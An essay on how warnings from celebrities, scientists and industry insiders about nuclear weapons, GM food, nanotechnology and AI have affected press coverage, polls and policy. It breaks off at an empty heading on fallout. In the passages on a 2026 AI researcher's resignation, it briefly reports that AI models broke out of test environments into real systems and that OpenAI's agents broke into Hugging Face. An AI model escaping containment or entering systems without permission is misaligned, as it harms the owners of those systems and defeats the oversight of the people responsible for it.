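# Celebrity and elite warnings about technology and their measured effect on public opinion and policy

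## What an elite warning is and how its effect can be measured

An elite warning is a public statement of danger by someone whose fame, office or expertise wins it attention. Scientists, executives, royals, novelists and film-makers have issued such warnings about nuclear weapons since 1945, genetic engineering since the 1970s, nanotechnology since about 2000 and, most prominently since 2014, artificial intelligence (AI). They usually want a treaty, a moratorium, a law, or at least a worried public that will press for one. Researchers have used counts of news stories, opinion polls, randomised experiments and archives to study whether the warnings have these effects. Their findings differ partly because each method measures a different step between the statement and the law.

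### Who gives the warning

A celebrity is famous for something other than the technology they warn about. When Prince Harry and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks), they brought an audience rather than knowledge of computing. The video creators behind Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition for a global slowdown, advertise a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, though people who follow several of the channels are counted more than once. The physicist Stephen Hawking was also a celebrity on the subject of AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he said full AI "could spell the end of the human race" when asked about an upgrade to his speech system.

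An outside expert knows the subject but does not work for the people building the technology. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer at the University of Montreal, is one. The astronomer Carl Sagan more or less qualifies too. He worked on the climatic effects of nuclear war, but he was also a "TV Personality", as a reporter put it in Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*.

An insider who breaks ranks has helped build a technology and then speaks against the way its owners are handling it. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI, and Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Breaking ranks matters to the definition because a chief executive who warns about his own product may be admitting a danger or promoting the product. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei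 of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction while running companies that were building the systems. Coxon addressed this suspicion by telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he no longer gained from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation. He had left two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is one borderline case, because unions, churches and campaign groups endorsed it as organisations, which is closer to lobbying than to an elite warning. The table lists the main warnings by date.

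| Date | Who | Warning or demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–46 | Manhattan Project scientists (insiders) | Nuclear war; civilian control and international cooperation |
| 9 July 1955 | Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others (mostly outside experts) | H-bombs could end the human race; governments should settle disputes peacefully |
| 13 January 1958 | Linus Pauling and 9,234 other scientists (mostly outside experts) | A UN petition to stop nuclear tests |
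| 26 July 1974; February 1975 | Paul Berg and fellow biologists (insiders) | A voluntary halt to some gene-splicing experiments, then the Asilomar conference |
| 30 October 1983 | Carl Sagan (outside expert, celebrity) | Nuclear winter |
| 20 November 1983 | The ABC television network | *The Day After*, a drama of nuclear attack |
| June 1998; June 1999 | Prince Charles (celebrity) | Newspaper articles against genetically modified food |
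| April 2000 | Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems (insider) | Robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could displace humanity |
| November 2002 | Michael Crichton (celebrity) | *Prey*, a novel about a runaway swarm of tiny machines |
| April 2003; July 2004 | Prince Charles (celebrity) | Risks of nanotechnology |
| October and December 2014 | Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking (celebrities) | AI as a threat to human existence |
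| 22 March 2023 | Bengio, Musk and others (mixed) | A six-month pause in training the strongest AI |
| 30 May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio, heads of AI companies (mixed) | AI as an extinction risk |
| 22 October 2025 | Scientists, royals, actors, politicians (mixed) | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| 25 May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV (celebrity by office) | The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*; "disarm" AI |
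| 28 July 2026 | Staff of AI companies (insiders) | Tools that would let the world slow AI down |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon (insider) | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" |

A pollster comparing opinion before and after a warning has to choose which date to use, because a warning can have more than one. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, dated it 22 March, but Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, so a poll taken on 25 March falls after the letter's date but before much of the public could have heard of it. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) was signed on 15 May and released ten days later. Signature counts also change. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 names for the July 2026 letter on its first day, and Nolan's *More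 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) gives more than 1,200 a day later.

The warnings differ in what they asked for. Russell and Einstein wanted governments to renounce war, because they thought a ban on the bomb alone was only a first step and would not hold once fighting broke out. Berg's group made a narrower request. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, they called on colleagues to hold off from two types of experiment: putting resistance genes into bacteria that lacked them, and joining animal virus genes to plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA). The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would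 not. The extinction statement two months later was a single sentence about priorities and proposed no policy. The AI staff of July 2026 did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Researchers can check whether a moratorium happened, but it is much harder to say what would count as success for a statement about priorities.

The warning people hear can differ from the one a public figure gave. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared "grey goo", an imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. He wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe in the scenario. He was worried instead about the testing and oversight of new materials.

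### The chain from statement to law

Between a warning and a law lie six links, and researchers measure each of them differently.

The first measure of a warning's effect is coverage, meaning how many stories it gets, on which pages and for how long. According to Pugwash's *Audio* (1955), an account of the London press conference, Russell feared that his manifesto would be a "damp squib", but the reporters' interest proved him wrong. Awareness is the share of people who tell a pollster that they have heard of the warning or the danger. Concern is the share who say that they are worried. Salience is how important people think the issue is compared with others, and pollsters usually measure it by asking for the top problems facing the country. Policy preference is support for a particular measure, such as a test ban or a pause. Policy is what legislators, regulators and treaty negotiators then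 do.

A warning affects fewer people at each step. If 300 of 1,000 adults hear a warning and one in ten of them starts to worry because of it, that makes 30 people, or 3 points on a national poll. If one in ten of those 30 comes to rank the danger among the country's top problems, salience moves by three people in a thousand. A poll of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of more than 4. So a warning could persuade a tenth of everyone it reached, which most campaigners would consider a great success, without causing a detectable change in the polls.

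A warning's reach also tends to look larger than it is. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure counts views on the social platform X, where one person can generate several. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, whether or not anyone reads or believes it.

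A warning can also affect policy or practice without first changing public opinion. The founders of the atomic scientists' movement appealed to lawmakers and the public at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists describes its early aims as atomic energy legislation, pursued in Washington, and public education. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, the education effort included a cheap paperback called *One World or None*. Berg and his colleagues wrote to other scientists in *Science* and *Nature*, and a voluntary halt among biologists did not need the public. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from flat polls that a warning failed, or from a new law that the public supported it.

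### When elites agree and when they split

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how elite talk moves mass opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mix of considerations for and against something like nuclear testing rather than a finished opinion, and they answer pollsters from whichever considerations come to mind. A message changes opinion by adding to this mix, but only if the person receives and accepts it. People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive it. People resist a message if they notice that it clashes with their political leanings. They need elite cues to notice this, which are signals from known people or parties that let them tell where a message stands politically without studying the question. Attentive people pick up more of these cues.

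The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it. Suppose a message from the other party's camp reaches 10 per cent of the least attentive people, and 80 per cent of those accept it. Then 8 per cent of that group change their minds. If the message reaches 50 per cent of the moderately attentive and half of those accept it, 25 per cent change their minds. If it reaches 90 per cent of the most attentive and 10 per cent of those accept it, 9 per cent do. The middle group changes most because few of the least attentive hear the message, while the most attentive usually reject it, knowing which side it comes from.

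When elites agree, people get no cues that would lead them to resist the message, so those who receive it tend to accept it. Concern rises on all sides, and most among attentive people. Zaller called this the mainstream effect. When elites split along party lines, attentive people follow their own side, so the gap between the parties is widest among those who follow the debate most closely. Zaller's main case was the Vietnam War, on which American elites were largely united early on and later divided.

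People who write warnings have often tried to appeal across political groups. In the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Russell and Einstein, 1955), the signatories promise "no single word which should appeal to one group rather than to another". The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. An Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, *Prince Harry, Meghan Join Call for Ban on Development of AI 'Superintelligence'* (2025), describes the choice of Bannon and Beck as an appeal to Donald Trump's movement. It is unclear whether a signature list can create agreement. The cues that matter are probably those of party leaders, and the Pope's encyclical set him against a Trump administration that, according to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation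 of AI in manifesto*, "has worked aggressively to deregulate AI development".

A long-standing objection to Zaller is that politicians read polls, so elites may be following the public they appear to lead. This objection is especially strong for warnings, as discussed below.

### Attention, trust and amplification

Three other bodies of theory cover links of the chain that Zaller treats lightly.

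Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think about, rather than on what they think of them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw began this research with a 1972 study of undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, whose ranking of the issues in the 1968 presidential campaign closely matched how much coverage each issue had received. Under this theory, a warning that makes headlines could raise an issue's salience, or its prominence in people's minds, without persuading anyone that the danger is real. It could also raise concern without raising salience, if prices or a war fill the news the following week.

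Research on source credibility suggests that whether people believe a warning depends partly on who gives it. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles under different bylines. An article on whether atomic submarines were feasible was attributed to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some readers and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. Later psychologists divided credibility into expertise, meaning whether the speaker knows the subject, and trustworthiness, meaning whether she says what she knows. They found that people trust a speaker more when she argues against her own interest. That would favour the insider who breaks ranks over both the celebrity, who lacks expertise, and the chief executive, who has a product to sell. Musk shows how a messenger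 can seem less trustworthy. The Associated Press reported that he was quietly founding an AI company while he was the pause letter's most prominent signatory.

The social amplification of risk, a framework that Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 1988, describes how journalists, activists, agencies and neighbours each receive a signal about a danger and pass it on stronger, weaker or changed. The reactions have further effects, such as boycotts, lawsuits and new rules, which become signals themselves. The headlines about grey goo were amplification in this sense, and the response to Coxon possibly was too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million. He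 explains the gap using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a belief gains plausibility because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so we can't judge whether Coxon is right from the size of the response.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Suppose concern does rise after a warning. Several things stand in the way of crediting the warning.

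Pollsters often don't ask about a danger until it is in the news, so the first poll tends to come after the warning. The Future of Life Institute released a national poll on the same day it launched the Statement on Superintelligence. The poll is a useful baseline for later comparisons, but it cannot show what the statement changed.

Other events can also explain a change in opinion after a warning, and researchers call such a rival explanation a confound. Sagan's article and *The Day After* came three weeks apart in the autumn of 1983. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, treats them as a pair, and a poll taken that December could not separate their effects. *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that the film drew about 100 million viewers and describes the period as a tense one in the Cold War. The effect of Coxon's resignation is at least as hard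 to isolate. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and public opinion had turned against new data centres in February and March. Lichtenberg thinks this backlash prepared the audience. Hinton had nothing comparable to build on in 2023.

Differences in question wording can make opinion appear to change when it hasn't, or hide a real change. A respondent may be "worried about AI" because of her job, her electricity bill or the end of the world. Summaries of poll results can also mislead. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, an account of the launch, that 5 per cent of Americans supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to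 superintelligence". His figure appears to be everyone who did not choose the status quo, which presumably includes people with no opinion. Comparing it with the result of a differently worded question from another year could suggest a large shift in opinion that never happened.

Warnings may also follow public worry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity's future, and says that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment". Similarly, *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that *Medical World News* ran a long article in May 1973, fourteen months before Berg's letter, to reassure readers against "disturbing suggestions" about human genetic engineering. If a famous person speaks up because the public is already uneasy, a chart of poll results will make it look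 as if the warning caused the unease.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a polling firm in a country with two language regions, North and South, asks 1,000 people in each region every month whether they are worried about a new technology. In the North, the share who are worried has risen by one point a month for a year, reaching 44 per cent in May. In June, a famous physicist warns on northern television that the technology could kill millions. In July, a factory using the technology catches fire, and media in both regions cover the fire heavily. By September the northern figure is 54 per cent, and the physicist's admirers say she has shifted the country's opinion by ten points.

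Concern was rising by one point a month, so four of the ten points gained over the four months would have come anyway if the trend had continued. To divide the other six between the fire and the warning, the analyst looks to the South, where the trend and the coverage of the fire were the same but hardly anyone heard the physicist. Concern there rose seven points, from 38 to 45 per cent. Subtracting the four points of trend leaves three for the fire. The warning accounts for the remaining 10 − 4 − 3 = 3 points.

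This three-point remainder is uncertain because it comes from four separate polls, each with its own sampling error. The combined margin is about 6 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be zero or nine points. The firm would need to interview roughly 4,000 people per poll to bring the margin down to the size of the effect. The subtraction is valid only if southerners would have reacted to the fire as northerners did. The warning and the fire may also have interacted. If northerners remembered the physicist only because a factory then burned, the two events produced the three points together, and the same speech in a year without a fire might have had no effect.

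## Media studies: how much coverage warnings won and how the press told the story

Press coverage is easier to measure than a warning's effect on public opinion or policy, because archives preserve the newspapers. Researchers usually use content analysis, in which they choose publications and dates, collect every article that contains certain words, and have coders (trained readers) answer the same questions about each one. Others can check the result by repeating the count with the same articles and questions.

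Durant and Lindsey (2000) applied the method to the argument over genetically modified (GM) food in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a report for the British Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. They searched eleven national newspapers from 8 January to 8 June 1999 for words such as "gene", "biotech" and "DNA", excluded stories about routine forensic DNA tests, and kept 1,854 articles. Coders recorded each article's format and, where possible, its size and the kind of journalist who wrote it. They also noted whether GM food was its subject or came up only in passing, and whether it mentioned organic farming or BSE ("mad cow disease"). Researchers at the London School of Economics checked 5 per cent of the sample and put the coders' reliability at 94 per cent.

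Durant and Lindsey's content analysis did not record who was giving a warning, so its figures can't show how many of the 1,854 articles mentioned Prince Charles.

Counts of press coverage measure what editors chose to print, not whether readers noticed or believed it, though researchers sometimes treat coverage as evidence of public opinion. Schummer (2004), for instance, counted the topics in 160 mostly American articles on nanotechnology and took the result as a guide to what interested Americans. Thompson (2011), in *News about Nanotechnology*, objects that news can set the limits of a debate but cannot predict public opinion. Editors have their own reasons for running a story. In early 1999, for example, the Daily Mail and the Express were in a circulation war, and each tried to outdo the other in opposing GM food.

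### GM food, 1998–99

In June 1998 Prince Charles called for a public debate on whether Britain should grow GM crops. That August Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Institute, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats, and the institute suspended him for announcing results that other scientists had not reviewed. Both warnings made news, but coverage was far heavier in February 1999, when GM food led the national press and broadcast news for eight to ten days.

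Another elite warning opened that peak. On 12 February the Guardian printed a letter from 22 scientists in support of Pusztai, which an environmental organisation had arranged. Durant and Lindsey think the letter "occasioned" the storm rather than caused it, and that another trigger might have worked as well. The dates support their view. By 4 February William Hague, the Conservative leader, had already called for a halt to GM foods, ending a long consensus between the parties. The Daily Mail launched its campaign on 6 February, and the Independent on Sunday followed a day later. Two events in 1996 lay behind this. A minister had told Parliament that BSE-infected beef was the likely source of a new fatal brain disease in people, and American exporters had begun shipping GM and ordinary soya mixed together, so shoppers could no longer easily avoid GM soya. A quarter of the articles on GM food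 in January 1999 also mentioned BSE.

The letter's effect in February 1999 can't be tested directly, but the warnings of 1998 allow a rough comparison. A more famous man and the same scientist had raised the alarm months earlier, before the parties split and newspapers took sides, and the response was much smaller.

Durant and Lindsey classed eight of their eleven newspapers as campaigning and three (the Times, the Sunday Times and the Daily Telegraph) as non-campaigning. The shares below come from adding up their published counts.

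| Subject of the article | Campaigning papers | Non-campaigning papers |
|---|---|---|
| GM food | 856 (62%) | 294 (63%) |
| Something else, with GM food mentioned in passing | 318 (23%) | 54 (12%) |
| Other biotechnology or genetics | 212 (15%) | 120 (26%) |
| Total | 1,386 | 468 |

Campaigning papers and the others gave GM food itself the same share of their articles. But the campaigning papers brought it into stories about other things twice as often and gave less space to the rest of biotechnology. They also printed more opinion, and sooner. Before February, about a third of their articles were commentary, while the other papers had none. Durant and Lindsey conclude that the campaigning papers drove the debate and the rest followed, and the timing supports this. The finding about opinion is partly circular, though, because Durant and Lindsey had identified some of the campaigning papers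 by their emotive language and calls to action.

Whether a paper was campaigning affected its coverage more than whether it was a tabloid or a broadsheet. On 16 February the Mirror called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying he ate GM food, while the Telegraph, which did not support his party, reported that he had endorsed it. But the Guardian and the Independent on Sunday, both broadsheets, also ran alarming headlines. In the two days when the story broke, political journalists wrote 45 per cent of the news articles whose authors the coders could classify, and science correspondents wrote none.

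Prince Charles's own effect is visible only at the end of the data. Commentary on GM food rose sharply in the first week of June, most of all in the tabloids, and Durant and Lindsey say this was "probably" due to his article in the Daily Mail on 1 June. An acquaintance of his, Captain Fred Barker, destroyed a trial field of GM crops at about the same time, which also made the news. Their sample stops on 8 June, so it can't show whether the rise lasted more than a week. They also treat the organic movement, in which the Prince was prominent, as a cause of the whole debate, because 13 per cent of the articles mentioned organic food. That is weak evidence of his influence, since an article could mention organic food for reasons unrelated to him.

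### Grey goo

When the Prince turned to nanotechnology in 2003, the press presented his concerns as a disaster story. Scotland on Sunday reported on 27 April that he feared science "could kill life on earth", and two days later the Guardian reported that he feared a "grey goo nightmare"; spiked's *Nanotechnology* (2003) lists both headlines. By 2 May, a Times Higher Education editorial, *'Grey-goo' scare stories don't merit new regime* (2003), had suggested that he had paid more attention to Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* than to the scientific literature.

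The Prince of Wales had probably been reading *The Big Down*, an 80-page study of nanotechnology by the campaign organisation ETC Group. The group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* reports that he had ordered several copies. Four of the study's pages discuss molecular manufacturing that could lead to grey goo, while much of the rest deals with the health effects of tiny particles, jobs and monopolies. The Prince later raised much the same questions in *An article by HRH The Prince of Wales on nanotechnology*, asking who would bear the risks and who would be liable. He described his first remarks as a "gentle attempt" to draw attention to the subject. If that is a fair description, journalists took only a few days to replace his regulatory concerns with the plot of a thriller.

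*The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press* (Anderson, Allan and colleagues, 2005) studied how national newspapers covered the subject around this time and singled out the Prince's intervention. Its sample probably matches the one in the same team's summary, *Nanotechnology in the news* (Petersen, Anderson and colleagues, 2006), which runs from 1 April 2003 to 30 June 2004. The study looked at framing, meaning which aspect of the subject a story stresses. According to Thompson's summary, the prominent frames included scientific discovery, science fiction or popular culture, and business. So grey goo and similar ideas had a large part in how newspapers explained nanotechnology, though most of the coverage was optimistic. The coverage appeared mainly in the elite press, so readers of the popular papers saw less of it.

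The sample begins only 26 days before the first of those headlines, and other researchers had found that nanotechnology was already appearing more often in the news from the early 2000s. The study is therefore better evidence of the kind of story the Prince prompted than of how many extra stories there were. It is also hard to tell how long his influence lasted. He was still disowning the phrase in an article in July 2004, fifteen months later, but Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004) describes that article as making the subject a focus of attention "once more", which suggests that interest had lapsed in between.

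Stories about the dangers of nanotechnology were rare in any case. Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf searched selected newspapers for articles on its health and environmental risks published between 2000 and 2004, and found 71 in the United States and 50 in Britain, according to the Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News*. The British figure is less than one a month, even though the period includes the grey goo headlines. The eleven newspapers Durant and Lindsey studied published about 230 articles a month on GM food in early 1999. The comparison is loose because the GM figure includes every article on the subject and the nanotechnology figure only those about risk, but that difference can't account for so wide a gap. The same prince warned about both technologies in the same national press, but the GM warnings concerned food that people were already eating, followed a food scandal,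 and came when an opposition party and several editors were willing to take up the cause. None of this was true of nanotechnology in 2003.

Article counts probably understate how alarming the news looked to someone leafing through it. Thompson reports that Friedman and Egolf found balanced stories often had negative headlines. She also cites Stephens (2005), who examined 350 articles from 93 outlets worldwide and found that stories in which the risks outweighed the benefits were more likely to be on the front or main news pages. When Petersen's team later surveyed 37 scientists, half called the reporting inaccurate and three-quarters called it sensational. However, Thompson's own study of 759 articles from the Guardian and the New York Times between 1986 and 2010 found the coverage overwhelmingly positive.

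### AI before and after the 2023 letters

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined thirty years of New York Times coverage of AI in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They found that discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009 and was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs had grown in recent years. The rise began five years before Musk and Hawking issued their warnings in 2014, so those warnings can't have started it. Despite its title, the study measured the content of one newspaper rather than public perception.

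In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund analysed 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and stories focused more on experts and political leaders and associated AI more with danger. The study can't show whether the pause letter caused the darker tone, because it compares two half-years and the letter came out in the fourth month of the boom, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter may have given journalists a way to write about danger, but it did not create their interest in AI.

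The pause letter also shows how much headlines can differ from the views of the people who signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories within weeks of the letter's release. They heard from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic fears in parts of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them that he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it.

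The signatories wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Many were preoccupied with problems they could already see, such as misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies, and all of them thought companies were moving too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, while others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed. By that standard the coverage was a success, but most of the public heard only from a few prominent signatories such as Musk and Tegmark and had no way of knowing how mixed the motives were.

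The interviews have limits. About a quarter of those approached replied, the sample leaned towards MIT, and people who thought the letter foolish had not signed it. The views of the 50,000 or so who signed later may differ. Still, the early signatories gave the letter its authority, and a reader who took them for hundreds of experts predicting catastrophe would have misread most of the people Struckman and Kupiec heard from. The organisers had trouble with the message too. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date, explains that the letter did not call for a ban on all AI research.

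### Why one resignation travelled further

Newspapers alone no longer determine how far a warning spreads. On X, Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew roughly a million views and about 5,000 reposts in its first 48 hours. Coxon posted on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* put the count above 115 million the next day, and Forlini's (2026) *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* put it above 150 million the day after that. Coxon's post therefore drew around 150 times as many views as Sharma's over the same length of time. View counts overstate the number of people reached, but they do so for all three posts, which can't explain a gap this large.

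Lichtenberg attributes the gap to anger over data centres, which by September had pushed governors of both parties to act against them. Sharma's case doesn't fit this explanation easily. He resigned just as opinion was turning, yet his post drew fewer views than Leike's had in 2024, when hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres. The explanation works only if the anger needed several more months to build. Lichtenberg would also need to explain why someone worried about an electricity bill would share a post about extinction, though distrust of the companies could well connect the two.

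Forlini points to a more direct cause: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that summer and gave the public a concrete case of AI going wrong. But the break-in alone can't be enough, because the July letter from AI company staff came after it had become news. Lichtenberg counts that letter among the warnings that did not have Coxon's effect.

Both writers also mention colleagues who supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called his account "broadly accurate". Their support would have made the post harder to dismiss and probably gave reporters a second source inside the company. The order of events is unclear. Hubinger and Benton may have helped spread the post, or they may have spoken up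 because it had already spread widely, and only an hourly record of views could settle the question. Seniority clearly does not explain the attention Coxon received, since Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, both outranked him when they left.

The post had already passed 115 million views when Axios reported that he had given up the shares, so that does little to explain the early surge.

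The remaining explanation is luck. A post can spread through an information cascade, in which people copy each other and stop using their own judgement. Suppose readers come across a post one at a time, each with a private hunch about whether it deserves attention. The first two are impressed and share it. The third has doubts but assumes the others noticed something she missed, so she shares it too. The fourth sees three shares and does the same, as does everyone after him. Even if the post reaches a thousand shares, they reflect the judgement of only two people. If the first two readers had been sceptical, the same post would not have spread. The outcome may depend on the hour of posting, the platform's algorithm or which large accounts were online at the time.

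Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades adds the claim that repetition itself makes a danger seem plausible. Coxon's warning was certainly repeated. He began a media tour on the day he posted, news organisations put him in their headlines, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. But view counts do not measure whether people changed their minds, as the theory requires. The theory also fits any outcome. If Sharma's post had spread and Coxon's had not, it would have explained that equally well.

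These accounts are compatible, and three resignations are too few to choose between them. Lichtenberg himself thinks a primed audience makes a cascade easier to start. Most likely, the summer's events made a huge response possible and luck helped decide which post got it. Durant and Lindsey concluded something similar about the scientists' letter of 1999.

Reporters soon asked what readers were supposed to do. Forlini complained that Coxon had proposed no legislation, identified no project to stop, and appealed mainly to other AI researchers. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing confidential. Prince Charles had raised a fairly specific list of questions, but the headlines were about goo. Coxon's message reached the public more or less intact, but reporters found that it lacked such specifics.

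## Polls before and after: nuclear weapons

American pollsters first asked about the atomic bomb in August 1945, the month the United States dropped it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The atomic scientists started their publicity campaign only that autumn, so the polling record, unusually, begins before the warnings. Most of the evidence comes from repeated polls, which put the same question to a new sample each time. These polls show whether overall opinion changed, but not whose opinion changed or why. A panel survey interviews the same people more than once, so it can compare those who encountered a warning with those who didn't.

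### Bikini and the atomic scientists, 1945–46

The atomic scientists told the public that other countries would soon have the bomb and that there was no defence against it, and concluded that an international body had to control it. In early 1946 a committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, proposed a study of public opinion about the bomb, built around the US Navy's coming atomic tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Interviewers went out in June, before the tests, and again in August. Some put short questions to large samples, and others held longer interviews in which people explained their answers. Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues (1947) published both parts in *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs*, and Cottrell and Eberhart (1948) followed with a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age*. Eberhart (1947)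 also summarised the longer interviews for the scientists in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

By August 1946, 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb. Most had taken in the scientists' first claim, that other countries would be able to build one before long. Only 2 per cent thought other countries never could, and 5 per cent thought it would take them ten years or "a long time", though at least a quarter had no idea. Only a quarter accepted the scientists' second claim, that there was no defence, while well over a third expected the United States to have one before any other country had the bomb. They trusted American science and reasoned that if scientists could invent the bomb, they could invent a defence, so the scientists' prestige weakened their message.

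International control was even harder to explain. A third of those interviewed could not say, even vaguely, what the United Nations was for. In a separate poll that July, only 29 per cent had heard of the Baruch plan, the official American proposal for international control. Fewer than 1 per cent had got most of their information about the bomb from books, so few people can have learned about it mainly from *One World or None*, the scientists' cheap paperback.

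Interviewers also asked how worried people in the country were about the bomb, and then, "How about yourself?" Half said they were not worried at all, many others were worried very little, and a quarter said they were worried. Only one in seven of the unworried gave a reason for thinking the bomb harmless, such as that nobody would ever use it. Most of the rest said there was no use worrying about something they could not help, or that it was the government's job. The unworried were only slightly more optimistic than the worried about a defence against the bomb or about other countries' progress. Eberhart therefore warned that repeating the claims on these two points would not necessarily make people much more concerned.

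Fear also did not reliably lead people to support the scientists' remedy. Some thought such a terrible weapon made war unthinkable and peace easier to keep. The great majority of those who knew of the United Nations opposed giving it control of the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean handing the secret to foreigners. Many had just said that other countries could soon build their own bombs.

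Measured support for international control of atomic weapons depended heavily on the wording of the question. Thomas Graham's *The Politics of Failure* (1989), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988. In March 1946, 72 per cent of respondents thought the world organisation should pass and enforce a law that no country could make atomic bombs. A month later, when Gallup asked whether the Security Council or the United States should have "the secret" of making them, 25 per cent chose the Security Council.

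Gallup's question about who should control the secret of the atomic bomb comes closest to testing the scientists' campaign, because Gallup first asked it before the campaign began. The share who wanted the Security Council to control the secret was 19 per cent in August 1945, 24 per cent that October, 25 per cent in April 1946 and 18 per cent in October 1946, after a year of campaigning and the Bikini tests. Gallup dropped a reference to England from the question during this period, which probably mattered little. On this evidence the campaign did not win people over to sharing control. However, the share of Americans who trusted Russia to cooperate after the war fell from 56 to 38 per cent between August and October 1945. Growing distrust of Russia may have offset the campaign's effect, and four national percentages can't show whether it did.

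The June and August surveys came before and after the Bikini tests, but the campaign was already more than six months old in June, so they can't settle whether it changed opinion. Between the two surveys, the proportion who knew of the tests rose from 75 to 89 per cent. The proportion who thought some other country already knew how to make the bomb went from 60 to 56 per cent, which is close to what chance could produce. A majority said afterwards that the bombs had done less damage than they had expected, so the tests seem to have mildly reassured people, though most still thought the bomb terrible.

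A larger shift followed the Soviet Union's first atomic test, which President Truman announced in September 1949. Support for international control that would require America to destroy its bombs was 39 per cent in February 1947 and 40 per cent that October, then rose to 57 per cent in October 1949. Some of the increase may have come from a change in the question, as pollsters had added words to make clear that other countries would be bound too.

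### Fallout and a test ban, 1954–63

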